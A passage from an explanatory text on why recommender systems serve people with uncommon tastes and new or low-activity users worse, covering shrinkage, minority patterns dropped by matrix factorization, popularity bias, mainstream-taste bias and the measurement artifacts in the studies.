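With s = 4 and T = 1, λ is 4. For someone who has rated n slow dramas, the minimum is at n/(n + 4) times the amount by which their ratings exceed the films' averages. The remaining fraction, 4/(n + 4), is B in the earlier example. The penalty has the same effect as adding four ratings that exactly match the films' averages.

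Suppose Ruth's true number is 1. Slow dramas average 3.5 stars, but she would give them 4.5 on average. Popular films average 4.2 stars, but she would give them 3.9. The table shows the service's predictions for her, averaged over the ratings she might have given.

| Ruth's ratings so far | Her estimated number | Prediction for a slow drama | Prediction for a popular film |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.50 | 4.20 |
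| 1 | 0.20 | 3.70 | 4.14 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 4.06 | 4.03 |

After four ratings, the estimate reflects half of Ruth's taste for slow dramas, but the popular film is still at the top of her page. When a user has given few ratings, films appear in nearly the same order as their general averages.

Salakhutdinov and Mnih observed this in data from the Netflix contest. They made a deliberately difficult sample of 50,000 users and 1,850 films, in which more than half of the users had fewer than ten ratings. For users with fewer than five ratings, their model, which was supposed to personalise its predictions, had almost the same error as a rule that predicts each film's average rating for everyone.

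Removing the penalty would not have solved the problem. On the full contest data, a model with no penalty reached a typical error of 0.9258 stars, then became much worse as training continued. A model with a small penalty reached 0.9253, while one with penalties ten times as large got no lower than 0.9430. Designers commonly try several penalty strengths and keep the one with the lowest error over all the held-out ratings, so people with uncommon tastes affect the choice only through their small share of those ratings.

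A second version of the model gives users a better starting point. Each film that a user has rated shifts that user's prior, so people who have rated the same films start from similar places. This version was considerably more accurate for users with few ratings, and the advantage faded as they rated more films. For 50,000 further users, Salakhutdinov and Mnih kept the list of films each had rated but discarded the ratings. Predictions from these lists had a typical error of 1.051 stars, compared with 1.073 for predictions from the films' averages. Ruth's choice of two slow dramas is therefore some evidence about her tastes even before she rates them. But these comparisons group users by how many films they had rated, so they don't show how the new starting point affected people with few ratings and uncommon tastes.

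### When a model drops a minority's tastes

The penalty on a user's vector matters less as that user supplies more ratings. A recommender can also lose information about a whole group, because it keeps only the strongest patterns in the table of users and films. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) prove what happens to a minority when the recommender discards that minority's patterns.

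Any table of ratings is a sum of simple patterns, each with a weight for every user and every film. The strength of a pattern is called its singular value. Suppose 900 people give 5 to one popular film, 100 other people give 5 to one niche film, and all the other entries are 0. This table has two patterns, one for each group. The singular value of each is 5 times the square root of the group's size, which is 150 for the larger group and 50 for the smaller. If the recommender drops every pattern with a singular value below 100, the larger group's ratings stay the same and the smaller group's all become 0.

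For the 100 people, all the films are now tied. The paper's model breaks ties in favour of popular films, so all 100 get the popular film, even though their true rating of it is 0. Under the general theorem, if the two groups like entirely different items and the cut-off falls between the strengths of their patterns, every majority user gets their favourite item and every minority user gets a popular item they don't like.

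Fedorova and colleagues use the dropped patterns to represent limited exploration, since no platform can try every item on every user. In their model, the result depends on the strength of the group's pattern. A member of the small group who already gives her favourite film top marks cannot improve her own result by supplying more evidence, though an uncommon person could in the two-page example.

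The theorem's conditions are strict. Even the weakest pattern in the majority's tastes must be stronger than the strongest in the minority's. A large and varied majority may well have some patterns weaker than those of a united minority. Fedorova and colleagues also give a version for groups whose tastes overlap.

Majority users can repair some of the damage by deliberately overrating a niche item. If enough of them do, its pattern becomes strong enough to survive the cut-off. The theorem covers niche items whose fans like nothing else. Those fans then get the item, and majority users still get their own favourites, as long as the inflated rating stays below the rating every majority user gives their favourite. Minority users who like other niche items are no better off. In a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 said they had chosen or avoided content to influence other people's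 feeds.

Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea on records from Goodreads, a site where readers list and review books. They trained a small language model on 85,238 users to pick, from four young-adult books, the two that a user had listed. On 21,310 other users, at least one of its picks was right 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for random guessing.

The overall score also hid poor results for readers of less popular authors. The researchers chose ten such authors and found readers who had listed their books. For each reader, the model had to choose between a book by the less popular author and one by a very popular author. Random guessing would be right half the time. The model did worse than that for eight of the ten authors, and for two of them it was right only 7 per cent of the time.

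The researchers then changed the training data to simulate 80 per cent of the readers of the most popular books each listing one of the niche books and reading earlier work by some of the ten authors. The rate rose to at least 90 per cent for every author, and overall accuracy hardly changed. However, each author had only 10 to 26 test readers, and few real campaigns could recruit 80 per cent of the mainstream audience. The experiment shows that the model could learn these readers' tastes once the training data contained enough examples.

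### A pull toward the nearest group

In the cases so far, errors made people's service more like the majority's. But Guo, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems*, describe a case in which minority users got too little of what the majority likes.

They simulated 20,000 users and 500 items on five topics, one of them a minority topic very different from the rest. A fifth of the users were minority users. Each of them liked the minority topic and one of the four majority topics equally, while majority users liked only majority topics. The researchers sampled a tenth of all possible ratings, about 50 per user, and trained an ordinary matrix factorization model on them. They then compared each user's top two recommendations with the two items the user would truly have rated highest.

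| Top two items for minority users | Model | True preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Items from the minority topic | over 99% | about 45% |
| Pairs that mix two topics | 0% | 30% |

These users had about 50 ratings each, so they were not especially short of data. The problem was that the model described each of them with a single vector. We can picture a user's vector as an arrow from a point, with four kinds of film to the north, east, south and west of it. The model recommends the films closest to the arrow's direction. An arrow pointing north-east brings up northern and eastern films together, but no arrow can rank both northern and southern films above the other two kinds. Guo and colleagues prove that when all item vectors have the same length, two items can be someone's top two only if they are neighbours in this sense.

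Because other users disliked the minority topic, the model placed that topic's items far from everything else. For each pair of items, the researchers created an imaginary user who liked those two and nothing else. When one item came from the minority topic and the other from a majority topic, the model recommended both only about 35 per cent of the time.

Recommendations in this simulation could not fall back to the general average. The model had no separate average for each item, so shortening a user's vector would not have changed the order of that user's recommendations. The order depended only on the vector's direction, and minority users' vectors pointed toward the minority topic.

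Whether this counts as homogenized service depends on which users one compares. Two minority users picked at random had a three-in-four chance of liking different majority topics, yet nearly everything they got came from the same minority topic. Service differed more between the two groups than interests did, because the model left out the majority topics that people in both groups liked. A measure of variety across the whole population could therefore be high even if everyone in the minority got much the same thing.

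Ordinary shrinkage can also move someone toward a group. A service may replace the population mean in its prior with the mean for people who resemble the user, as the second version of Salakhutdinov and Mnih's model roughly does. This helps if the user is typical of the group. But tastes usually vary less within a group than across the population, which makes T smaller and the pull stronger. If T falls from 1 to 0.25 in the worked example, B after sixteen ratings rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Someone who loves slow dramas but differs from other slow-drama fans in some respect would then need four times as many ratings before her own record counted as much as the group's mean.

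Guo and colleagues propose giving each user several vectors and scoring each item by the vector that suits it best. They prove that if users have at least two vectors, any two items that are each available on their own are also available together. The proof shows what multi-vector models could represent, but the experiments trained only single-vector models, so how well multi-vector models would learn is untested. Making the single vectors longer did not help in practice, even with 128 numbers per user.

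They also trained the ordinary model on about nine million real ratings by around 70,000 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Among the 400 most popular films, only 8 per cent of the possible pairs were the model's top two for anyone, and the most similar films appeared together almost 100 times as often as the least similar. Many of the missing pairs may be ones that nobody wanted. The researchers could check this in the simulation because they had created the tastes themselves, but MovieLens has no record of what its users truly liked.

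## People with uncommon tastes and the recommendations they get

Researchers studying whether real services give worse recommendations to people with uncommon tastes have to infer which users have such tastes from ratings, views and plays. Different measures can classify the same person differently.

### Measures of an uncommon taste

One measure of how uncommon a person's tastes are is the share of popular items in their record. Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, count a film as popular if it is among the 20 per cent with the most ratings. They call the 20 per cent of users with the lowest share of popular films niche users. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) sorts users the same way.

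This share reflects what people chose to watch, whether or not they liked it. It also depends on how much they have watched. Only about 780 of the roughly 3,900 films in Abdollahpouri's data can count as popular, so someone who has rated 1,500 films must have rated at least 720 unpopular ones, or 48 per cent of the films they rated, however ordinary their tastes.

Another approach is to compare people's opinions. In *Collaborative filtering algorithms are prone to mainstream-taste bias*, Analytis and Hager (2023) correlate each user's ratings with every other user's, using the items both have rated, and then average each user's correlations. A high average means the person mostly likes what others like, and an average below zero means they tend to like what others dislike. Analytis and Hager also measure how widely a person's correlations vary, which they call taste dispersion. A person with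 a low average and high dispersion disagrees with most people but has some close matches.

An outlier score measures how isolated a person's record is, for example by its distance from the few records most like it. Members of a small group with the same rare taste may agree with hardly anyone outside the group and still not be outliers, because their records are close to one another.

Suppose Ruth has now rated 50 films, and 40 of them are slow dramas that few people have seen. Only 20 per cent of her films are popular, so she counts as a niche user. But most other subscribers have rated only the popular films on her list, so her average similarity to them depends on those films. If a typical subscriber gave four of them 5, 4, 3 and 2 stars, and Ruth gave them 5, 4, 4 and 2, the correlation is 0.92, and her tastes count as mainstream by this measure. If she had given the same films 2, 4,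 4 and 5 stars, the correlation would be −0.92, with no change in her share of popular films. Her outlier score depends mainly on the dramas. She has close neighbours if thirty other subscribers have rated most of the dramas much as she did, and she is isolated if nobody has.

Whether someone's tastes count as unusual also depends on the comparison group. Bauer and Schedl, in *Global and country-specific mainstreaminess measures* (2019), studied about 53,000 users of Last.fm, a music platform, and found large differences in listening between the 47 countries where they lived. Someone who listens to what is popular in their own country can therefore have unusual tastes by worldwide standards.

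Some researchers choose the users for whom an existing algorithm works worst and call them non-mainstream. This is a reasonable way to test a remedy, but it cannot show that uncommon tastes lead to poor recommendations, because these users were chosen for getting poor recommendations.

### A test in which everyone rated everything

Analytis and Hager tested five collaborative filtering algorithms. One predicts from similar users and another from similar items. Two, NMF and FunkSVD, are forms of matrix factorization. The fifth, EASE, is a newer method that learns how strongly liking one item predicts liking another.

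The researchers used three sets of ratings: films from MovieLens, jokes from the site Jester, and photographs of Londoners' faces. They trained the algorithms on 60 per cent of each person's ratings, used another 20 per cent to adjust the settings, and tested the algorithms on the last 20 per cent. They repeated the process five times with different splits.

The main score is the share of item pairs in a person's test set that the algorithm ranked in the same order as the person did. Random guessing would get 50 per cent of pairs right. The table gives the results for NMF and for the algorithm with the best average on each set of ratings.

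| Ratings | Algorithm | Worst-served 1% of users | Average | Best-served 1% of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | NMF | 41.4% | 69.2% | 79.9% |
| Faces | Similar users | 46.1% | 71.0% | 80.1% |
| Jester | NMF | 43.4% | 61.2% | 79.1% |
| Jester | Similar users | 45.0% | 66.1% | 79.8% |
| MovieLens | NMF | 43.2% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| MovieLens | FunkSVD | 43.5% | 65.0% | 81.4% |

The gap between the best-served and worst-served users was 34 to 40 percentage points for every algorithm on every set of ratings, so switching algorithms would hardly have narrowed it. The algorithm with the best average on this score also did best for the worst-served 1 per cent. That was not true of a second score, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking. On MovieLens, FunkSVD had the highest average on the second score (0.94 out of 1) but the lowest result for the worst-served users (0.54, against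 0.55 to 0.62 for the other four algorithms).

The gap in the Faces and Jester data cannot come from unequal amounts of data about people or items, whereas in most datasets the worst-served users could simply have supplied fewer ratings. All 2,513 people in the Faces data rated every face, and the researchers kept only the 14,116 Jester users who had rated all 100 jokes. Within each dataset, every person therefore supplied the same number of ratings, and every item received the same number. Atypical people were still at a disadvantage because the data included fewer people like them.

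Analytis and Hager then tested how well a user's average similarity to others predicted their score. The table gives the share of the variation in users' scores that each set of characteristics explained, as a range across the five algorithms. They calculated these shares for users whose scores they had not used to fit the prediction.

| Ratings | Average similarity | Average similarity and dispersion | Six characteristics from earlier research |
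|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 57–86% | 72–86% | 17–24% |
| Jester | 22–86% | 64–86% | 0–4% |
| MovieLens | 12–52% | 12–54% | 3–18% |

The six characteristics include the number of ratings a user has given and the popularity of the items they rated. Neither differs between users when everyone has rated every item, which partly explains the poor results in the last column for Faces and Jester. Similarity explains less on MovieLens, where many pairs of users have rated few of the same films, which makes their correlations unreliable. Analytis and Hager set the correlation to zero for pairs with fewer than two films in common.

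The algorithms work better for people whose tastes resemble other people's, a pattern Analytis and Hager call mainstream-taste bias. People whose similarity to others was low on average but varied widely still got fairly good predictions, presumably because the algorithms could learn from their few close matches. Predictions were worst for people whose similarity to others was low on average and varied little.

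A low average similarity can also come from careless rating rather than an uncommon taste. A careless rater of jokes will agree with nobody, and no algorithm can predict their ratings. Researchers use the term "grey sheep" for users whose opinions don't correlate with anyone else's, and Analytis and Hager note that these users' records look much like randomly generated ones. So some of the variation that similarity explains must come from people whose ratings are unpredictable, and paying more attention to their individual records would not help them.

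### Scores below chance

A ranking unrelated to a person's tastes would put half of their pairs of items in the right order on average. A ranking that consistently does worse must tend to oppose their tastes. A pull toward the majority could produce such a ranking for someone who dislikes what most people like, since ordering items by average rating would get most of this person's pairs wrong. Analytis and Hager suggest that random recommendations might serve some of these users better.

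But the worst-served 1 per cent are defined by their low measured scores, and some of them were probably unlucky. In the Jester data, each test used 20 jokes. For a person whose ratings were completely unpredictable, the score would have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points on one test and just under 4 when averaged over five independent tests. About one such person in twelve would then average 45 per cent or less by luck alone, and 45 per cent is the figure for the worst-served users under the best algorithm. Treating all of these low scores as real would repeat the mistake of taking Jay Johnstone's good start to the 1970 season as his true ability.

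Luck doesn't explain why similarity predicts scores so well across the whole range of users. The scores alone are consistent with a pull toward the majority but do not prove it, because a model could also score below 50 per cent for other reasons, such as assigning a person to the wrong group, as in the simulation by Guo and colleagues. To show that the majority's tastes caused the errors, researchers would have to check whether the model put the wrongly ordered pairs in the order that most people prefer.

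### Film viewers with niche tastes

Four years earlier, Abdollahpouri and colleagues had compared three groups of film viewers using about a million MovieLens ratings by 6,040 users. Unpopular films made up more than half of a typical niche user's record. At the other extreme, popular films made up an average of more than 85 per cent of the records of "blockbuster-focused" users, the 20 per cent with the highest share of such films. The remaining 60 per cent of users had "diverse" tastes. Niche users had rated the most films and blockbuster-focused users the fewest, so the niche users were not short of data.

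The researchers adjusted four collaborative filtering algorithms to be about equally accurate overall, then produced ten recommendations for each user. All four recommended a higher share of popular films than users had in their own records, and the difference was largest for niche users. Of the four, SVD++ came closest to the mix of films people had rated.

They also measured a film's popularity by the share of all users who had rated it, and compared the average popularity of a group's recommendations with that of its records:

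change in popularity = (average for recommendations − average for records) / average for records

This increase was largest for niche users with every algorithm, but the formula makes that result likely. Suppose everyone gets the same list, and on average 40 per cent of users have rated each film on it. If the films in niche users' records average 10 per cent and those in blockbuster-focused users' records average 20 per cent, the increases are 300 per cent and 100 per cent. The formula is good at detecting homogenized service, but it does not measure how much less niche users would enjoy the list. Abdollahpouri and colleagues left the question of how relevant the recommendations were to each group for later work.

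A follow-up, *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues, 2021), examined the 111 most popular films, which made up less than 3 per cent of the catalogue but received more than 20 per cent of the ratings. An algorithm that predicts from similar items recommended only these films, even to the third of users with the most niche tastes. A rule that recommends the most popular films to everyone did the same, by design. The 111 films also made up more than 64 per cent of the recommendations from one matrix factorization method and more than 74 per cent from another.

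The follow-up also introduced User Popularity Deviation, a measure that divides items into very popular, moderately popular and unpopular, then compares the proportions in a person's record with those in their recommendations. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) points out that a list can get the same score for being too popular as for being too obscure, and that the measure misses differences within each category. The paper also criticises comparisons of average popularity. Someone who likes both huge hits and very obscure songs can have the same average as someone who likes only moderately popular ones, so a service could match that average and recommend nothing the person wants.

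### Music listeners outside the mainstream

In *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation*, Kowald, Schedl and Lex (2019) repeated the film study with 3,000 Last.fm users and 352,805 artists. They split the users into three groups of 1,000 by how closely each person's listening overlapped with everyone else's. The algorithms predicted how much a person would play an artist, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The table gives the average error.

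| Algorithm | Least mainstream | Middle | Most mainstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages for the user and the artist | 43.0 | 33.9 | 40.7 |
| Similar users | 49.8 | 42.5 | 46.0 |
| Similar users, adjusted for averages | 46.6 | 37.6 | 43.3 |
| NMF | 38.5 | 30.6 | 37.3 |

The least mainstream listeners always had the largest errors, only 3 to 8 per cent larger than those of the most mainstream listeners but 17 to 27 per cent larger than those of the middle group. The researchers suggest that the middle group did best because its members had listened to more artists, 715 on average against about 500 in the other two groups. If so, a person's activity affected the errors separately from their tastes, and perhaps more.

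Most of the music algorithms recommended artists who were more popular than those people already listened to, but unlike with films, the increase was not clearly larger for the least mainstream group. Kowald, Schedl and Lex suspected that the much larger number of artists explained the difference. In a later summary, *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain*, Kowald (2025) instead attributes it to people playing the same music repeatedly, since the measure counts each artist once however often someone has played them.

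The 2025 summary also covers films and anime, with 3,000 users for each. Errors were between 5 and 11 per cent larger for the users least interested in popular items than for those most interested in them. The mix of genres recommended to the first group also differed more from the mix in their own records. These results extend the earlier finding to other kinds of entertainment, but they come from studies published between 2020 and 2023, so they don't test it on newer recommenders.

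In *Support the underground*, Kowald, Muellner and colleagues (2021) limited differences in activity by keeping only users with between 4,688 and 14,787 recorded plays. They measured how closely each user's ranking of artists by plays matched the ranking by everyone's combined plays. They compared the 2,074 users with the lowest agreement, the "beyond-mainstream" group, with 2,074 randomly chosen other users. All four algorithms made errors about 4 to 7 per cent larger for the beyond-mainstream group.

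The group's average hides large differences among its members. The researchers sorted the group's music into four clusters by sound, then assigned listeners to the clusters. The table shows the errors for NMF, the most accurate algorithm.

| Listeners | Number | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rock, punk and hip-hop | 919 | 59.7 |
| Folk and singer-songwriters | 369 | 57.2 |
| Electronica | 642 | 56.6 |
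| Ambient | 143 | 54.2 |
| Mainstream comparison group | 2,074 | 54.8 |

The ambient listeners had the smallest errors, though their difference from mainstream listeners was not statistically significant. They listened to much the same music as one another and also played music from the other clusters. The hard rock listeners differed most from one another and seldom played music from other clusters. These results resemble Analytis and Hager's finding that a rare taste is less of a disadvantage if other people share it.

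The errors on the music scale also depend on how people spread their plays across tracks. In the 2021 study, each person's most-played track had a value of 1,000 and their least-played track a value of 1. If someone plays one song constantly, nearly all their other tracks will have values close to 1 and be easy to predict, whereas the values for someone who plays each track one to three times will be spread across the whole scale. A difference of 5 per cent between groups could therefore reflect their listening patterns as well as how well the algorithm learned their tastes.

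### Popularity bias and shrinkage

The film and music studies attribute the worse service to popularity bias, the tendency of recommenders to favour items that many people have already used. This bias concerns which items the service recommends, whereas shrinkage, as described so far, moves an estimate of a person toward the average person. The two are easy to confuse because both can fill Ruth's page with what most people watch.

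Recommendation services have to estimate the quality of films, and they often shrink those estimates toward the average. Suppose films average 3.5 stars, and a service gives that average as much weight as 20 ratings when it estimates a film's quality.

| Film | Number of ratings | Average rating | Shrunken average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous film | 1,000 | 4.0 | 3.99 |
| Obscure film | 10 | 4.6 | 3.87 |

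The obscure film has the higher average rating, but the service ranks it below the famous one because fewer people have rated it. This is sensible when the service has no other information, since ten ratings could easily come from the director's friends. But it could also lead the service to underestimate films that suit Ruth, even if it had exact information about her tastes.

Popularity bias also has causes unrelated to shrinkage. Recommending a film gets it more ratings, which can lead the algorithm to recommend it more often. Shrinkage can occur without popularity bias too. A service that treats Ruth as an average subscriber could recommend an obscure film to her if the few people who had seen it rated it very highly.

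In the Faces and Jester data, the algorithms served people with uncommon tastes much worse, even though every item had the same number of ratings. Popularity bias therefore cannot have caused the gap, but shrinkage or a shortage of similar users could have. The niche film viewers, by contrast, had the longest records, so shrinkage should have affected their own estimates less than those of other users. The popular films on their lists probably had more to do with how the algorithms treated films.

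Popularity bias can mean several things. Schirmer and colleagues distinguish the average popularity of everything a service recommends, the concentration of recommendations on a few items, and the mismatch between the popularity of what a person has chosen and what they are offered. A service could improve on the first two by recommending more obscure films to everyone, but Ruth might be no better off if those films didn't suit her.

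### What tests on past behaviour can show

All of these comparisons of users are offline tests. The researchers either hid part of each person's record and checked the algorithm's output against the hidden part, or compared the recommendations with the whole record. They did not ask the users what they thought of the recommendations.

This matters most for people with uncommon tastes. If a test counts only films in the hidden part of Ruth's record as successes, recommending an obscure film that she would have loved but never came across counts as a failure. The record may also reflect earlier recommendations, so a niche viewer who watched some popular films because the site suggested them appears to have chosen them freely. The mix of obscure and popular films in someone's record is also only a rough guide to what they want next, because a person who has rated hundreds of obscure films might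 be glad of a good popular one.

Kowald's list of future work includes studies with live users. *Decoupled Recommender Systems* (2025) simulated a single recommender serving both mainstream and niche consumers, and the niche consumers benefited much less throughout. But the size of such a gap depends on the simulation's assumptions.

### Recommenders built on language models

Unlike a collaborative filter, a language model can draw on text about obscure films and music, so it might depend less on finding people with tastes like Ruth's. But popular works take up more of its training text. *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025) describes two ways these models can come to favour popular items. Further training on recommendation data may teach a model the popularity patterns in those data, and a model that receives only a prompt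 still relies on associations with popularity from its original training. *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2026) also reports, in its review of the research, that popularity bias persists in models that work from a prompt alone.

Several recent tests found better results for common interests or popular items:

- In *Towards Next-Generation Recommender Systems* (2025), language models tended to make more accurate recommendations for interests that more users shared, perhaps because such interests were easier to recognise. The advantage did not hold everywhere. Less popular books were sometimes easier to identify, because they existed in fewer versions.
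- *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) separates items with below-average popularity from the rest. These items made up 40 per cent of the models' wrong predictions and 15.4 per cent of the correct ones in one set of results, but 44.5 and 38.6 per cent in another.
- *Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs* (2026) used ratings from MovieLens and counted all but the top 20 per cent of films as niche. Asking the model to avoid recommending only popular films produced somewhat more niche films, but still too few for the users who wanted them.

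These results are more about how popular items and interests are than about how similar one person's tastes are to other people's. They are consistent with mainstream-taste bias but, unlike the Faces and Jester data, they don't separate it from popularity bias.

*Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?* (2025) reports that, in four kinds of shopping data, predictions made from simple averages of a user's past ratings and an item's quality had errors as low as those of the best existing methods. These averages reflect how generously a person rates, but not which things that person likes. A recommender can therefore have a low error averaged over all users without having learned anything about individual tastes, a problem that also affects older studies.

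The paper proposes a different test, in which the recommender ranks several people by how much each liked the same item. Predicting the item's average rating for every person doesn't help, because it leaves everyone tied. The 19 language models tested, all available by January 2025, generally did poorly, and larger models were not always better than smaller ones.

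## New and low-activity users and the recommendations they get

A service has little evidence about people who have just joined or who seldom use it. Estimates based on short records have larger errors on average, so both groups should get less accurate recommendations than heavy users. Several studies report such a gap. But heavy users also differ from other people in ways besides the length of their records, and part of the gap comes from how researchers measure it.

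### Active and inactive shoppers

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, compared active and inactive customers using Amazon data on beauty products, groceries and health products. They classed the 5 per cent of customers with the most purchases in the training data as active and the rest as inactive. They also tried defining activity by total spending and by the price of the most expensive item a customer had bought.

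The researchers trained four algorithms on 80 per cent of the purchases and kept 10 per cent for the final test. For each customer, each algorithm ranked the held-out purchases together with 100 random products the customer had not bought. The researchers scored the top ten products in each ranking with NDCG, which gives more credit for purchases near the top of the list and reaches 100 per cent if all the held-out purchases come first.

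On groceries, a neural network scored 68.3 per cent for active customers and 36.1 per cent for inactive ones. Across all the algorithms and products, the gap ranged from 18 to 32 percentage points. It fell to between 9 and 14 points when the researchers defined activity by the highest price paid.

The data covered only people with at least five purchases, so none of them was as new as Ruth. About four-fifths of the grocery customers had fewer than ten purchases in the training data, while the most active 5 per cent had at least twenty.

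### Why the test favours active users

Li and colleagues also used a score called F1, which combines the share of the list that is correct with the share of held-out purchases that the list contains. If a list of ten contains h of a customer's m held-out purchases, then

F1 = 2h/(10 + m)

A customer with one held-out purchase can score at most 2/11, or 18 per cent, even if that purchase tops the list. Grocery customers averaged about ten purchases in all, so many of the inactive ones must have had only one held out.

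Suppose an algorithm works equally well for everyone, so that each held-out purchase has a 50% chance of ranking above all the random products and otherwise misses the top ten. The table shows the resulting scores.

| Held-out purchases | Highest possible F1 | Average F1 | Average NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 9% | 50% |
| 3 | 46% | 23% | 59% |
| 5 | 67% | 33% | 62% |

The algorithm finds half of the purchases in every row, but F1 more than triples from the first row to the last. NDCG rises too, because a customer with several held-out purchases is more likely to have at least one of them at the top.

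The number of held-out purchases could explain the whole F1 gap in the grocery data, where the neural network scored 36.0 per cent for active customers and 12.5 per cent for inactive ones. If a customer has one held-out purchase, a score of 12.5 per cent means the network found 69 per cent of held-out purchases. A customer with 32 training purchases would have four, and a score of 36.0 per cent then means it found 63 per cent. The NDCG gap of 32 points is harder to explain this way, since the number of held-out purchases accounts for only 12 points in the invented example.

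### Datasets with little or no gap

*Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rahmani, Dehghan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on eight datasets covering films, music, books, shopping, consumer opinions and visits to places. It used the same 5 per cent rule and six algorithms, one of which recommends the most popular items to everyone. The table gives NDCG for Epinions, a consumer review site, and for Last.fm. The scores are much lower than in the Amazon study because the algorithms chose from the whole catalogue.

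| Algorithm | Epinions, most active 5% | Epinions, everyone else | Last.fm, most active 5% | Last.fm, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| BPR | 5.5% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| PF | 7.5% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| WMF | 5.8% | 2.2% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| NeuMF | 8.7% | 4.3% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| VAECF | 8.0% | 4.3% | 6.5% | 5.6% |

On Epinions, every algorithm scored roughly two to three times as high for the active users as for the less active ones. On Last.fm, two algorithms did better for the less active listeners, and only WMF, a form of matrix factorization, did much worse for them. Foursquare, which records visits to places, showed a similar pattern.

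The Last.fm result may simply reflect how little the two groups differed in activity. In the study's training data, the "active" listeners averaged 27 interactions each and everyone else averaged 24. On Epinions, the averages were 91 and 24. The Foursquare result is harder to explain, because its active users had about twice as much data as the others (37 interactions against 18).

In the first row of the table, everyone on Epinions got the same ten popular items, regardless of how much the algorithm knew about them. The list still scored twice as high for active users as for less active ones, about the same ratio as for the neural network NeuMF. The reason may be that active users had more held-out items, which gave any list more chances to include one. Rahmani and colleagues suggest instead that less active users tend to choose more obscure items, but this seems less likely because their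 popularity figures imply that active users on Epinions had the more obscure records.

Li and colleagues also tried to narrow the gap by re-ranking each customer's list. When the neural network recommended groceries, re-ranking raised the score for inactive customers from 36.1 to 39.2 per cent and lowered the score for active customers from 68.3 to 50.0. The overall score still rose slightly, because 95 per cent of customers were inactive. But Rahmani and colleagues note that this method assumed access to the correct answers, which a real service would not have. When they replaced the answers with estimates, re-ranking narrowed the gap by an average of 42 per cent and raised overall NDCG by about 4 per cent.

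### Hiding part of a person's record

Researchers can hide part of a person's record and see how much worse the predictions become, rather than compare different people. That way, the person's tastes and the test stay the same.

In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) tested how much data a recommender needs. European law bars companies from processing more personal data than their purpose requires. The researchers used about 2,500 MovieLens users who had each rated at least 45 films. They trained two algorithms on the complete records of 70 per cent of these users, but gave them only a few ratings from each of the others. The table shows the typical error, in stars, when the researchers chose those few ratings at random.

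| Ratings the algorithm saw | Similar users | Matrix factorization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.86 |
| 7 | 1.01 | 0.84 |
| 15 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| All those available | 0.92 | 0.82 |

Reducing a person's record to three ratings raised the error by 15 per cent for the algorithm that predicts from similar users and by 5 per cent for matrix factorization.

The NDCG of matrix factorization, a measure of ranking quality, was about 0.79 whether the algorithm was given one of a person's ratings or all of them. A person's own ratings therefore barely improved the order in which it ranked films. Hiding data did more damage when the researchers removed the general averages for films and users from the predictions. An algorithm can need little data about each person because it hardly personalises its rankings.

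Although these average losses were small, some individuals had large losses. Biega and colleagues tried to predict who would lose most from six characteristics, including the length of people's records and their similarity to other users. For the similar-users algorithm, these explained at most about 10 per cent of the variation. The error tended to rise most for people whose predictions from the full record had been the most accurate, which conflicts with the researchers' remark that hiding data harms underserved users most. Luck may be part of the reason, since each person's test covered only about 20 films. If someone's error was unusually low by chance, almost any change to the predictions would tend to raise it.

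A language model can also do worse when it relies on too little personal data. In *Aplaud*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict people's answers to survey questions, first on everyone's answers and then with a small set of adjustments for each person. They tested it on 200 people from each of two Pew surveys, one on gender and leadership and one on trust in science. The table gives the percentage of answers it predicted correctly.

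| Share of the person's training data used | Gender and leadership | Trust in science |
|---|---|---|
| None (model without personal adjustments) | 65.2% | 72.1% |
| 10% | 63.3% | 69.1% |
| 20% | 65.1% | 72.2% |
| 40% | 66.8% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 68.4% | 79.4% |

People typically had only 20 to 40 answers, so a tenth of their data was perhaps two to four answers. With so few, the personal adjustments made predictions less accurate than the shared model's. The adjustments began to help clearly at about 40 per cent of each person's data. Even the shared model had some personal information, because its prompts included a short profile of the respondent.

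On trust in science, the model with a tenth of the data did better than the shared model (0.50 against 0.45) on a second score, which gives rare and common answers equal weight. The adjustments seem to have improved its predictions of less common answers while making it less accurate overall. On gender and leadership, it did worse than the shared model on both scores.

### When to stop relying on the majority

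In *Aplaud*, personal data became useful after perhaps ten answers. Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2015), in *You're special, but it doesn't matter if you're a greenhorn*, studied when such data becomes useful to people who rely on others' opinions to make choices. They took 14,000 of the Jester users who had rated all 100 jokes and divided them into communities of 250. For each person, they revealed some ratings and tested how well different strategies predicted which of two other jokes that person would find funnier. The table shows the results with 90 ratings revealed.

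| Strategy | Pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Copy a random person | 54% |
| Copy the most similar person | 59% |
| Average everyone's ratings | 62% |
| Average the ratings of everyone with positively correlated tastes | 63% |
| Average the ratings of the ten most similar people | 64% |
| Average everyone's ratings, weighted by similarity | 64% |
| Use the person's own ratings of similar jokes | 65% |

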